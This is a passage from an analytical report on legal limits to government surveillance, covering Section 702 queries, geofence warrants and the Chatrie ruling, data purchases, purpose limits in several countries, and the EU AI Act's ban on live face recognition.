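That is a good answer about privacy, but not about the statistics. The rules for US-person queries exist because picking out one American from a mass of foreign messages is a separate intrusion, and the filter did that. Once an ordinary query needed a lawyer's approval, the filter, which needed none, became more attractive, so part of the drop in 2024 could be a move from counted searches to uncounted ones. Nobody can test this without historical records. It is less likely to explain the much larger drop of 2021 and 2022, which followed changes to the default and to batch jobs.

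The FISA Court reportedly described similar tools in its still-classified opinion of March 17, 2026. The public doesn't know how often staff used them or whether the searches were proper. The board's staff published their report two weeks later, but it covers only procedures the court approved up to 2025. The FBI's gap arose because officials defined "query" more narrowly than the law did, and the same problem will arise when a language model reads the same messages.

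### The lapse and the argument over warrants

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, about eight weeks after the expiry date in the 2024 act. The agencies can keep collecting until March 2027 because the law lets the FISA Court's March approval run its full year. The query rules that the court approved should bind the FBI until then. The duty to audit every US-person query ended separately, no later than April 20, 2026, and since then the Justice Department has been able to choose whether to continue full audits.

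Congress would have to pass a new law before the court could approve another year of the program. In June, two senior senators raised the alternative of an executive order, which would return the program to something like its legal basis after September 11, 2001, when it relied on a presidential authorization. The hardest question in the unresolved dispute over renewal is whether the FBI should need a judge's permission to read an American's messages. In 2024, an amendment requiring that permission failed in the House by a single vote.

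Opponents of a warrant rule say the fall in searches shows the 2024 reforms are working. Just Security responds that the number of searches doesn't settle whether the searches are constitutional, and that a smaller number makes warrants more practical. Most proposals would let the FBI check whether an American had been in contact with a target before seeking a warrant. According to government statistics, that step would remove 62% to 98% of warrant applications.

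Applying those percentages to the 7,413 query terms of 2025 gives about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. The FISA Court issued 278 probable-cause orders in 2025, so the extra work could be modest or could multiply its caseload by ten. The upper figure is probably too high, because several terms may concern one person and the proposals include exceptions.

The courts have not settled the constitutional question. Three federal appeals courts have held that the government needs no warrant for incidental collection. One of them, the Second Circuit, decided in 2019 that a later search for an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The trial judge in that case then ruled the searches unconstitutional.

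A single rule would not suit all US-person queries. ODNI estimates that in 2025 the FBI used 786 query terms mainly to protect the American being searched for, who might be the target of foreign hackers. An agent can hardly show probable cause against a victim, so these searches need an exemption or the victim's consent. Another 3,934 terms concerned people who were already targets or subjects of FBI investigations. In those cases the agent is more likely to have evidence to show a judge, and the American has more to lose from a mistaken search.

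Just Security adds that a warrant rule could make agents less timid, because an agent with a weak case would risk only having the court refuse. That might ease the fear of discipline, but it would do little about the paperwork, since a court application takes longer to prepare than the form FBI staff already find burdensome.

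## Warrants and the purchase of data without one

An FBI lawyer already has to approve each search for an American in foreign-intelligence data, so the argument for a warrant depends on what a judge would add. A judge does not work for the FBI, while even a careful and honest FBI lawyer shares the agency's goals and its fear of missing an attack. A judge also needs probable cause for the particular search, and the warrant must describe that search narrowly enough to prevent an open-ended one, as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in June 2026.

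A warrant application also leaves a sworn record outside the agency, which a defense lawyer can attack if the case goes to trial. An officer who has to spend time writing an affidavit and waiting for an answer will skip a search that hardly matters, so a warrant requirement can restrain an agency even if judges never refuse.

Warrant requirements seem to have discouraged trivial surveillance. They have done much less to prevent inaccurate warrant applications, and nothing to limit the use of data that an agency can buy.

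### British councils and the school catchment area

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 let local councils secretly follow and film people to prevent or detect crime or disorder. A council official could approve the surveillance. In early 2008 Poole Borough Council watched Jenny Paton's family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular primary school. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful. By then newspapers had found other councils using the same power against dog fouling and littering.

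Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Since November 1, 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval. Under regulations that took effect the same day, a council can use this kind of surveillance only to investigate offenses with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or the sale of alcohol or tobacco to children.

Councils then used the power far less. In a 2010 report, the campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 operations by 372 councils over two years, or about 4,300 a year. The Liberal Democrats later used freedom-of-information requests to count about 2,800 operations over five years, or about 560 a year, and *The Guardian* published the results in December 2016. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because only 283 councils answered the later requests and the five years began before the new rules. But even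 if the true annual figure for the later period was 50% higher, use had fallen by about four-fifths.

Magistrates were not the only reason surveillance fell. Authorizations for public bodies other than the police and similar agencies, a category that includes government departments, had already dropped from 9,894 in 2008–09 to 8,477 the following year, after the embarrassment at Poole. Councils lost much of their funding from 2010, and from 2014 a central department took over their investigations of benefit fraud, one of the main reasons for surveillance. The crime threshold also ruled out the least serious cases before any magistrate saw them. Some surveillance may also have continued uncounted, since the 2000 act protects a council that gets authorization but does not make all unauthorized surveillance illegal.

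Still, the two reforms complemented each other. The threshold determined which offenses were serious enough to qualify, and an official had to explain each case to an outside magistrate.

### What a low refusal rate shows

American judges almost never refuse a surveillance application. In 2015 federal and state judges authorized 4,148 wiretaps in criminal cases and, according to the federal courts' annual report, denied none. From 1979 through 2012 the FISA Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about one in 3,000. Critics cite such figures when they call the court a rubber stamp.

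The figures would look much the same if the system worked perfectly. Government lawyers know what a judge expects and don't file applications they think will fail, so even a strict judge may refuse very few if the lawyers can predict the rulings. The FISA Court's staff also discuss drafts with the government, which can then add facts or withdraw a request. Judge Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate in 2013 that about 24% of applications over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions.

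Later statistics, which count proposed applications as well as final ones, support Walton. In 2017 the FISA Court received 1,614 applications. It denied 26 in full, denied 50 in part and modified 391, so it changed or refused 29% of them. The old count missed most of the court's influence, although some modifications may be minor and the public can't see which ones mattered.

To learn whether judges approve bad applications, someone has to take approved ones and check them against the evidence.

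### Applications with errors that judges could not see

The Justice Department's inspector general has reviewed surveillance applications to the FISA Court. The first report, in December 2019, covered four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It found 17 significant errors and omissions. Agents had left out information that weakened their case, and an FBI lawyer had altered an e-mail about Page's earlier relationship with the CIA. Four different judges had approved the applications. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two orders lacked a sufficient basis.

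The inspector general then examined 29 other applications. The FBI requires agents to keep a file with a document supporting each fact they tell the court. The FBI could not at first find the file for four of the 29. By September 2021 the auditors had found more than 400 places where the files did not properly support the application. The Justice Department reported 209 errors to the court and considered four of them material. At least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications since 2015 had missing or incomplete files.

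Most of these errors were small, so the Page case looks unusually bad. But the judges couldn't tell a bad case from a good one, because they rely on the facts the agency gives them. In an ordinary criminal case, the defendant may later see the affidavit and challenge it. Few targets of FISA surveillance ever learn of it, so this check, one of the main advantages of a warrant, is mostly missing.

The number of probable-cause orders from the FISA Court has since fallen, from 1,184 in 2018 to 430 in 2021 and 278 in 2025. Stricter preparation after the Page report probably made agents more selective, which would mean that the work of preparing applications restrained the FBI more than judges' refusals did. However, the decline had begun by 2019, and the pandemic also reduced investigations.

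### Secret searches, mostly for drugs

Delayed-notice warrants show another limit. With one of these, officers can search a home or office in secret and tell the occupant later, usually within 30 days, though a judge can extend the delay. Some courts allowed this before 2001, and Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act gave it a clear basis in federal law. Officials defended the section as a way to avoid tipping off terrorists. The courts' reports to Congress describe a different use:

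| Fiscal year | Requests, including extensions | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76%) | 37 (0.9%) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 (75%) | 31 (0.5%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84%) | 51 (0.5%) |

Terrorism accounted for three of 763 requests in 2008 and for 58 in 2012.

Using Section 213 in drug cases isn't mission creep as defined here, because Congress openly wrote the law to cover any federal crime. Secrecy is also useful in these cases, since agents who find a stash may want to wait for the supplier. But the public heard the law defended as a way to fight terrorism. The warrant requirement could not have prevented this mismatch, because the judge asks whether there is probable cause for the particular search and a good reason to delay notice, and a drug case can pass both tests. Congress is responsible for judging whether the power as a whole has drifted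 from its justification, but Section 213 had no sunset clause to force it to do so.

### Searching for everyone near a crime

A geofence warrant starts with a place and a time and makes a company work out whose phones were there, whereas most warrants start with a suspect or an address. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The data came from Location History, an optional feature that more than 500 million people had switched on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

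In *Chatrie*, the Virginia case described earlier, the police had video of a robber who seemed to be talking on a phone, but no name. Their warrant had three steps:

| Step | What Google gave the police | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions within 150 meters of the credit union over one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Movements inside and outside that circle over two hours, without names | 9 |
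| 3 | Names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who later confessed and pleaded guilty. Police had used the technique to identify him after ordinary detective work stalled.

The magistrate had little control over how the list shrank, although people generally expect a judge to do that narrowing. The warrant required only that officers "attempt to narrow" the list and gave no criteria. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that the officers first asked for further data and account details on all 19 phones, and reduced the number only because Google insisted. Even the data on the final nine showed three people's trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

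### From a week of tracking to two hours

Whether the police had needed a warrant depended on the "third-party doctrine". In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in records they give to a bank or a telephone company, because they take the risk that the recipient will pass them on. If the doctrine covered phone location records, police could trace almost anyone's past movements without a warrant.

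*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search because the records revealed far more than a canceled check and nobody who carries a phone can avoid creating them. It left open whether police could obtain less than a week's data without a warrant.

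*Chatrie* closed that gap in June 2026. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that two hours of location data are enough, because a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan answered that Google had prompted users repeatedly, warning some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and that nearly everything on a smartphone requires an opt-in. The government's lawyer conceded that tracking someone into a home would "probably" be a search. Kagan replied that police can't know beforehand where the data will lead, so whether the tracking is a search can't depend on what they find.

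Five justices, including Kagan, joined that reasoning in full. Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote on the different ground that the location record was Chatrie's own property, even though Google stored it.

In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the Court had described its *Carpenter* decision as narrow and that the majority had now erased its limits. He pointed out that most Google account holders do not use Location History, and that the search centered on a credit union, where a customer can hardly expect privacy. Alito also thought the Court should not have decided the case, because the officers had relied on a warrant in good faith and the evidence against Chatrie would almost certainly remain admissible. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that the ruling probably won't help Chatrie, but says it is important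 for future police conduct.

Alito also asked where the third-party doctrine now ends, which Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* also discusses. A person's Google searches or Venmo payments can be as revealing as an hour of their movements. The majority compared location records to e-mails, photographs and calendars but did not rule on any of those.

### What the lower courts still have to decide

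The ruling requires a warrant, with the usual exceptions for emergencies, but does not explain what makes a geofence warrant valid. The Court sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. Jackson would have held the second and third steps invalid. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, had supported the government. He argued that there was probably no search and that a narrow enough warrant can satisfy the Constitution at the first step, but he was unsure whether the second step was valid. He supported the government even though, as described earlier, he believes that courts should tighten the rules when technology gives police much more power.

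The possible standards differ widely. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes one that would require police to have probable cause to believe that everyone inside the fence committed the crime, which would rule out nearly all such warrants. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at oral argument that it might be enough if everyone inside was probably a suspect or a witness. That would permit many more warrants, perhaps including one covering everyone at a protest where somebody broke a window.

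A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the *Chatrie* warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* reported on October 20, 2026, that the court had scheduled argument.

Police can also ask a company who searched for a certain phrase, or who typed a certain kind of request into an AI chatbot. State courts already disagree about whether police need a warrant to find out who searched for a keyword. The law firm Paul, Weiss contrasts a 2023 Colorado decision that required one with a 2025 Pennsylvania decision that did not.

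Whether police need a warrant to search license-plate camera records is also unsettled. In *Chatrie* the Court distinguished an older ruling partly because that ruling concerned a car on public roads. A police department could cite that passage to defend searches of Flock's camera network. Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that the distinction will last, since a record of everyone driving up to a clinic reveals much the same thing as a record of who was inside.

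### A design change that removed the data

Google had made most of this dispute obsolete before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled. In July 2025 it finished moving Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Apple, Uber and other companies had also received such warrants, but Google was the only one known to have complied.

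The change restricted police access more than the ruling did. Under a warrant requirement, police can still get the data if they persuade a magistrate, but Google no longer has any data to give them. The change also ended the old system's benefits, including its use in solving robberies like this one.

But the protection depends on Google's design for one product, which the company could reverse without asking anyone. Other apps still keep location records on their own servers. The UNC School of Government cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company keeps customers' locations. The digital-rights group EFF adds that police can still ask phone companies for data on every device near a cell tower, or turn to data brokers.

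### Data that agencies buy

Data brokers collect personal information from many sources and sell it. Much of their location data comes from ordinary phone apps, whose users seldom know where it goes. An agency needs no warrant to buy this data, and no judge hears about the purchase.

The Defense Department has acknowledged buying commercial data but has not revealed how much. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects what journalists and legislators have found. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Defense Intelligence Agency has received phone location data, including data from devices in the United States. Several military branches have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records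 a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history and the contents of messages.

According to Just Security, agencies read *Carpenter* as a rule about compelling a company to produce records, so they conclude that it does not apply when a company sells them willingly. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden the same in 2021. It added that its staff needed special permission to search the American part of its location data, and had received it five times in two and a half years. That suggests internal restraint, but the agency set the rule itself and could relax it.

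Agencies have a respectable case for buying data without a warrant. Government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it ignored openly available data about adversaries, as The Spokesman-Review notes. A foreign government or an insurance company can often buy the same records, and it seems odd to forbid only the agencies charged with protecting the country. But the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and not private buyers because the government can arrest people or put them on a watchlist, and an insurance company can't.

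Official policy leaves most decisions to the agencies that buy the data. A 2024 framework for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial data, but does not name location tracking as an example. Each agency decides whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal amount about their "pattern of life", and then chooses the safeguards, such as written justifications or the deletion of Americans' details. Just Security points out that the framework also does not address the possibility that language models will weaken some of these controls.

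Buying data lets an agency obtain information that would otherwise require a judge's permission, without anyone outside the agency reviewing the case. This is not necessarily mission creep, since the agency may have clear authority to buy the data.

### What models add to purchased data

Purchased data was once hard to use in bulk. Older software linked datasets through something they shared, such as a name or a phone number. Language models can also work from free-form text, and in the tests described earlier they sometimes identified people who had left no name. According to Just Security, an analyst can start from a trait instead of a person and ask, for example, who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration raids.

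The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about purchased data. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a *New York Times* report that the department wanted to use the company's model on bulk commercial data about Americans, including their locations and web browsing. Anthropic refused, though it had agreed to let the NSA use the model on material collected under FISA, according to The Spokesman-Review. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The Pentagon's technology chief replied that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Both statements can be true if, as Just Security argues, the department does not count purchased data as surveillance.

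### Whether *Chatrie* reaches purchases

The Court did not address purchases, and its wording supports both sides. Near the start, Kagan writes that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", which describes an order, not a sale. Later she writes that the search happens "when they acquire that information", which would also cover a purchase. The law firm ZwillGen reads the case narrowly, as clearly settling only that the government needs a warrant to compel a company to produce location data.

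Laperruque and Ringrose argue that the majority's reasoning also applies to data the government buys. The majority held that people who use their phones normally are not sharing private information that companies can then pass freely to the government. If so, it makes little sense for the protection to vanish because the government paid for the data. Someone who installs a flashlight app that secretly sells their location has chosen to share even less than Chatrie did.

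That argument is persuasive about the user's privacy, but it doesn't fully answer the agencies. In *Chatrie* the government forced Google to search its records, whereas a broker offers its records for sale. Constitutional limits on searches generally don't apply to what a private company does on its own initiative. Consent may also matter, especially if an app's terms openly allow the sale. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also argues that the data it buys is linked to advertising codes, not phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose call this argument spurious. Anyone who can connect a code to a home address can usually work out whose phone it is.

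The courts probably won't settle this soon. Agencies rarely disclose their purchases, so few people can show that a purchase affected them, and the *Chatrie* litigation has already lasted years. Congress could act faster. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

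## Laws that limit data and systems to stated purposes

A purpose limit is a legal rule that officials may use a dataset or system only for stated purposes. It applies after agencies have acquired information, while the bills on data purchases would control how they acquire it. Unlike a warrant, which a judge grants for one search on the facts of one case, a purpose limit covers every use of the whole dataset, and legislators usually set it before anyone knows which cases will arise. It can therefore stop uses that no judge would otherwise hear about, such as a tax office sending thousands of addresses to immigration officers.

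Purpose limits can fail because their wording is too broad, because officials stretch an exception, or because legislators later change the law. The limits on the British DNA database were worded so broadly that police could use it for almost anything connected with crime. Later changes are harder to spot, since a statute on another subject can override a limit without mentioning the protected data.

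### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, recorded when users had been near each other. The government told the public it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 officials admitted that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations and, as Thai PBS World reported, had already done so in a murder case.

Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already entitled the police to demand data from anyone, and the government's promise did not change the code. In a speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition politician Sylvia Lim argued that the government could have avoided the uproar by being clear about this from the start instead of giving blanket assurances (Lim, 2021).

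The government introduced that bill as an urgent measure on February 1, and parliament passed it the next day. Since March 1, 2021, the law has allowed officials to use personal contact-tracing data only to trace contacts or to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, murder, kidnapping and rape. According to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, the government would have to return to parliament to add to the list.

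Within those categories, the police kept broad access. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told parliament that they can demand data from everyone, including witnesses, and are likely to approach witnesses first to avoid alerting a suspect. The law also does not cover anonymized data. Smart Nation Singapore's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* gives the example of the total number of people checking in and out of a mall.

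The law allowed police to use the data for more than the government had promised, but for less than they already could. Singapore's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, Bhatia (2021), told the UN's privacy rapporteur in a letter that the law narrowed what police could do and was not an instance of "function creep". That is a fair description of the law, which parliament passed openly. The murder case is harder to classify, because a statute authorized the police to take the data but users had provided it on a different understanding.

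In September 2021 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that the police had not used contact-tracing data in any investigation from February to August. This suggests restraint, although the police may have had no case that called for the data. The evidence also comes from the ministry that runs the police.

### The Privacy Act and "routine use"

In the 1960s, American officials proposed a single computerized center for the records of many federal agencies. The public outcry led to congressional hearings and eventually to the Privacy Act of 1974. Salvaggio (2025) recounts in *The AI State is a Surveillance State* that a government committee whose principles informed the act worried less about outsiders breaking into databases than about "'authorized' access for 'unauthorized' purposes".

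The Privacy Act forbids an agency to give a person's record to another agency without that person's written consent, with some exceptions. One is for "routine use", which the act defines as using a record for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". An agency must publish a notice of any new use at least 30 days in advance and accept comments, but it writes the notice itself, so the main restraint is the requirement that the purposes be "compatible". Courts have required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the old purpose and the new one. In 1987 the White House budget office interpreted the exception much more loosely, to cover any use that the executive branch considers "necessary and proper".

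The Trump administration tested the exception in 2025 by expanding a system called SAVE. Since 1986, government agencies had used it to check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for public benefits. In March 2025 the president ordered DHS to help states check the citizenship of voters. Two months later DHS connected SAVE to the Social Security Administration's records, added people born in the United States and let states search for many voters at once. The two agencies published the required notices more than five months after the expanded system launched. In its notice, DHS said the new uses would take effect on December 1, the last day for comments.

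In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the expansion in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Social Security had collected the data to administer benefits and establish who could work, and the judge found that these purposes had no connection with checking voters. Social Security had warned that its citizenship information might be out of date for other purposes. The system had wrongly identified some citizens as noncitizens, and states had canceled their voter registrations.

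The government appealed, arguing in its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) that the law did not prevent it from telling states whether it could verify a voter's citizenship. The D.C. Circuit, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), refused to suspend the ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on September 25 by six votes to three.

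In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the US Supreme Court relied on a 1996 immigration law that bars agencies and officials from restricting the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority concluded that this clause probably overrides the Privacy Act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the clause stops officials from obstructing the exchange but does not cancel privacy laws. The majority called that distinction "illusory", because an official who withholds data under a privacy law is also restricting the exchange.

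The order is temporary. The Court has not finally decided the case or considered what "compatible" means, so the trial judge's interpretation of routine use may still matter for other data. But for citizenship records, a general clause in a later law has probably overridden the purpose limit, although Congress never amended the Privacy Act to allow a national system for checking voters. The use of Social Security records has clearly widened, and the public knows how largely because the League of Women Voters and EPIC sued, which brought the agencies' internal documents into court.

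### Tax addresses for immigration officers

Congress protects tax records with a more precise law, section 6103 of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service can share certain information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax, but the requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation can receive the information, and they can use it only for that investigation.

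In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share data with ICE under this law. ICE asked for information on 7.6 million people on June 5 and on 7.3 million on June 24. The IRS rejected both requests as legally deficient, according to Fox News' *Tom Homan draws down 700 federal agents from Minneapolis*, but accepted a third. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that the third request covered about 1.28 million people and that the IRS disclosed addresses for 47,289 of them.

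An agency that asks the IRS for a person's address must first supply one itself, to show that it already knows something about that person. The IRS largely ignored this requirement. For 42,695 of the people, it matched a name and taxpayer number without comparing ICE's address with its own records. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could be a zip code, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5% of the 47,289 disclosures, which all went to a single ICE employee, involved incomplete or insufficient addresses.

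Several groups sued, and the main rulings came within a year:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2025 | Federal trial court in Washington | The IRS may share data with ICE only in strict compliance with section 6103 |
| February 5, 2026 | Federal trial court in Massachusetts | ICE may not view or use the data it has received |
| February 24, 2026 | D.C. Circuit | The agreement between the agencies can stand, because the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses on a proper request |
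| September 8, 2026 | D.C. Circuit | The November order stands, because the procedure the IRS actually used probably broke the law |

The two appeals decisions are consistent because the agreement's terms complied with the statute, but the IRS did not follow them. ICE can still lawfully request one suspect's address, and nothing in the rulings prevents it from making many such requests. The law does appear to rule out a bulk transfer to an employee who then passes the addresses on to investigators.

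The government argued that an officer can be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at the data. It also complained that the November order would hinder law enforcement. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the D.C. Circuit called this complaint "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The government has also appealed the Massachusetts order. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, judges at an October hearing suggested that the government's interpretation could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns.

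The tax law's purpose limit has held better than the Privacy Act's. A judge can check whether a request contained an address and who received the answer more easily than whether two purposes are compatible, as the Privacy Act requires. The tax law may also be less exposed to the 1996 immigration clause, since a home address is not clearly information about citizenship or immigration status.

The evidence that the law narrowed the sharing is fairly good. IRS staff refused the two largest requests, and the trial court in Washington now requires the IRS to give notice before making disclosures, though it can file that notice under seal to protect investigations. The public learned of the faulty matching from an IRS official's sworn statement in February 2026. But the court orders came after ICE had received the addresses, and outsiders have little way to check whether anyone there is using them.

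### German police software and new inferences

In Germany, purpose limits are part of a constitutional right to control the use of one's personal data. Police can generally reuse data for the same task without new justification. To use it for another purpose, they need a law that permits it. For data from intrusive surveillance, the new purpose must also be serious enough to justify collecting the data again by similar means. Police could not, for example, use wiretap data from a terrorism case to investigate shoplifting.

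The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) considered whether this rule is enough when software searches the data. The state of Hesse had bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and passed a law for it the following year. The system, hessenDATA, combined police databases with phone records and the contents of seized phones. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of these relied on a clause that allowed its use to prevent crimes even without a specific danger. Hamburg had passed a similar law but never used it.

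The court found both states' clauses on preventing future crimes unconstitutional. Its reasoning had four main steps:

1. When police link old records, they use them beyond the reason for which they collected them, so the ordinary purpose rules apply.
2. Software can also produce new knowledge, such as a profile of someone's movements or relationships. This is a separate intrusion on privacy and needs its own justification.
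3. The purpose rules date from a time when people reviewed the data and could only do so much work. Since software removes that practical limit, the rules may no longer be enough on their own.
4. The law must therefore restrict which data and methods the police can use. If it allows extensive analysis, it must require at least an identifiable danger to something especially important, such as human life.

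*Chatrie* did not settle how American law treats new inferences from old data. The German court treated such inferences as an intrusion even if the police had obtained every record lawfully. It did not decide whether the safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems, because the complainants had not properly raised that issue.

The ruling voided Hamburg's clause without banning the software, and it let Hesse keep using its own clause until September 30, 2023. Until then, police there needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would endanger lives or national security. They also had to write a justification for each case and leave out data from the most intrusive methods, such as wiretaps and undercover work.

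Hesse amended its law in 2023. GFF, the civil-rights group behind the original complaints, argues in *Information and resources on automated data analysis* that the new version leaves essential rules to the police. GFF filed another complaint in 2024, which is still pending. On a separate page about the case, it objects that the system can still take in data on uninvolved people, for instance from searches of every phone near a cell tower. In June 2025 the Green group in Hesse's parliament also asked the state's constitutional court to review the law (*Normenkontrollantrag*, 2025).

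Other states also responded with laws for the software. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's Palantir system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). GFF says the Bavarian police then used the system for at least a year without that legal basis, and GFF has challenged the law that followed. North Rhine-Westphalia extensively rewrote its law in late 2025, and its police can still use Gotham. In 2026, federal ministries drafted bills on automated analysis for national law-enforcement agencies.

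The judgment made the legal conditions stricter, and for several months it sharply restricted what Hesse's police could do. It is much less certain whether they now run fewer analyses, because the figure of 14,000 cases predates the ruling and the later court challenges concern what the law permits rather than how often the police use the software. Meanwhile, the software has spread to more states.

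### Live face recognition in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act limits how a technology is used, rather than how a dataset is used. Since February 2, 2025, it has generally banned police from using live "remote biometric identification" in public places. This technology compares the faces or other physical traits of passers-by with a database, without their active involvement. The European Parliament supported a complete ban in June 2023, but negotiators added exceptions that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

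The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to allow them. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before police act on it.

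The AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification does not cover searches of recorded footage. Under the European Commission's guidelines, police cannot avoid the ban by adding a minor delay. But a force that searches yesterday's video would come under the Act's looser rules for "high-risk" systems, and such a search may be enough to find out who attended a protest. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether the ban is "much ado about nothing".

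A broader gap is that the Act exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whichever agency operates them. An intelligence service could therefore scan a crowd without meeting any of the Act's conditions, although national law and human-rights law would still apply. If the police then used the same system to look for ordinary suspects, the Act would cover that use, because the system would no longer be used exclusively for national security. But the Act could be enforced only if someone outside the agency found out about that use.

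The ban has led to little visible enforcement against police. The Future of Privacy Forum found that all related cases so far concerned private companies, notably the face-recognition firm Clearview AI, and relied on data-protection law. Police may be obeying the ban, or regulators may not be finding violations. Police must notify two regulators of each permitted use, which should eventually provide a count. But without a count from before 2025, it will be hard to show that live scanning has declined.

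### The police case for broader purposes

Hesse's government made the most serious argument against narrow purposes. It pointed to murders across Germany by a neo-Nazi group called the NSU, which it said had exposed problems in how police shared information. Each police system had its own purpose limits and authorized users, so police could miss a warning sign when the relevant records were in different systems. On this view, purpose limits can cause the failures for which the public later blames the police. The Constitutional Court accepted that the software could find some information more effectively than less intrusive methods could. Hesse's argument supports linking records in murder and terrorism cases, but hardly justifies doing so for every crime.

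These limits can also cause delay. In a document from the Landtag of Baden-Württemberg, the state's parliament, part of the case for using Gotham is that some analyses would otherwise have been impossible or taken hours or days longer. In a kidnapping, the victim could die because of such a delay. The EU's rule for emergencies is a reasonable answer, because it lets police act at once and explain themselves the next day.

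Officials can also argue that it would be perverse to ignore evidence the state already has. Few people would want detectives to leave a murder unsolved because the useful record came from a health app. Singapore's parliament accepted that argument for serious crimes but not for others, which seems sensible.

Using data beyond its stated purpose can damage the program that collected it. Contact-tracing apps work only if people are willing to use them, and tax collection depends on people giving accurate information. Nina Olson, who heads the Center for Taxpayer Rights, told FedScoop that trust in the tax system depends on protecting taxpayers' information. An immigrant who expects the IRS to give their address to ICE has a reason to stop filing, which would leave both agencies without the address.

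## Inspectors, courts and committees that oversee agencies

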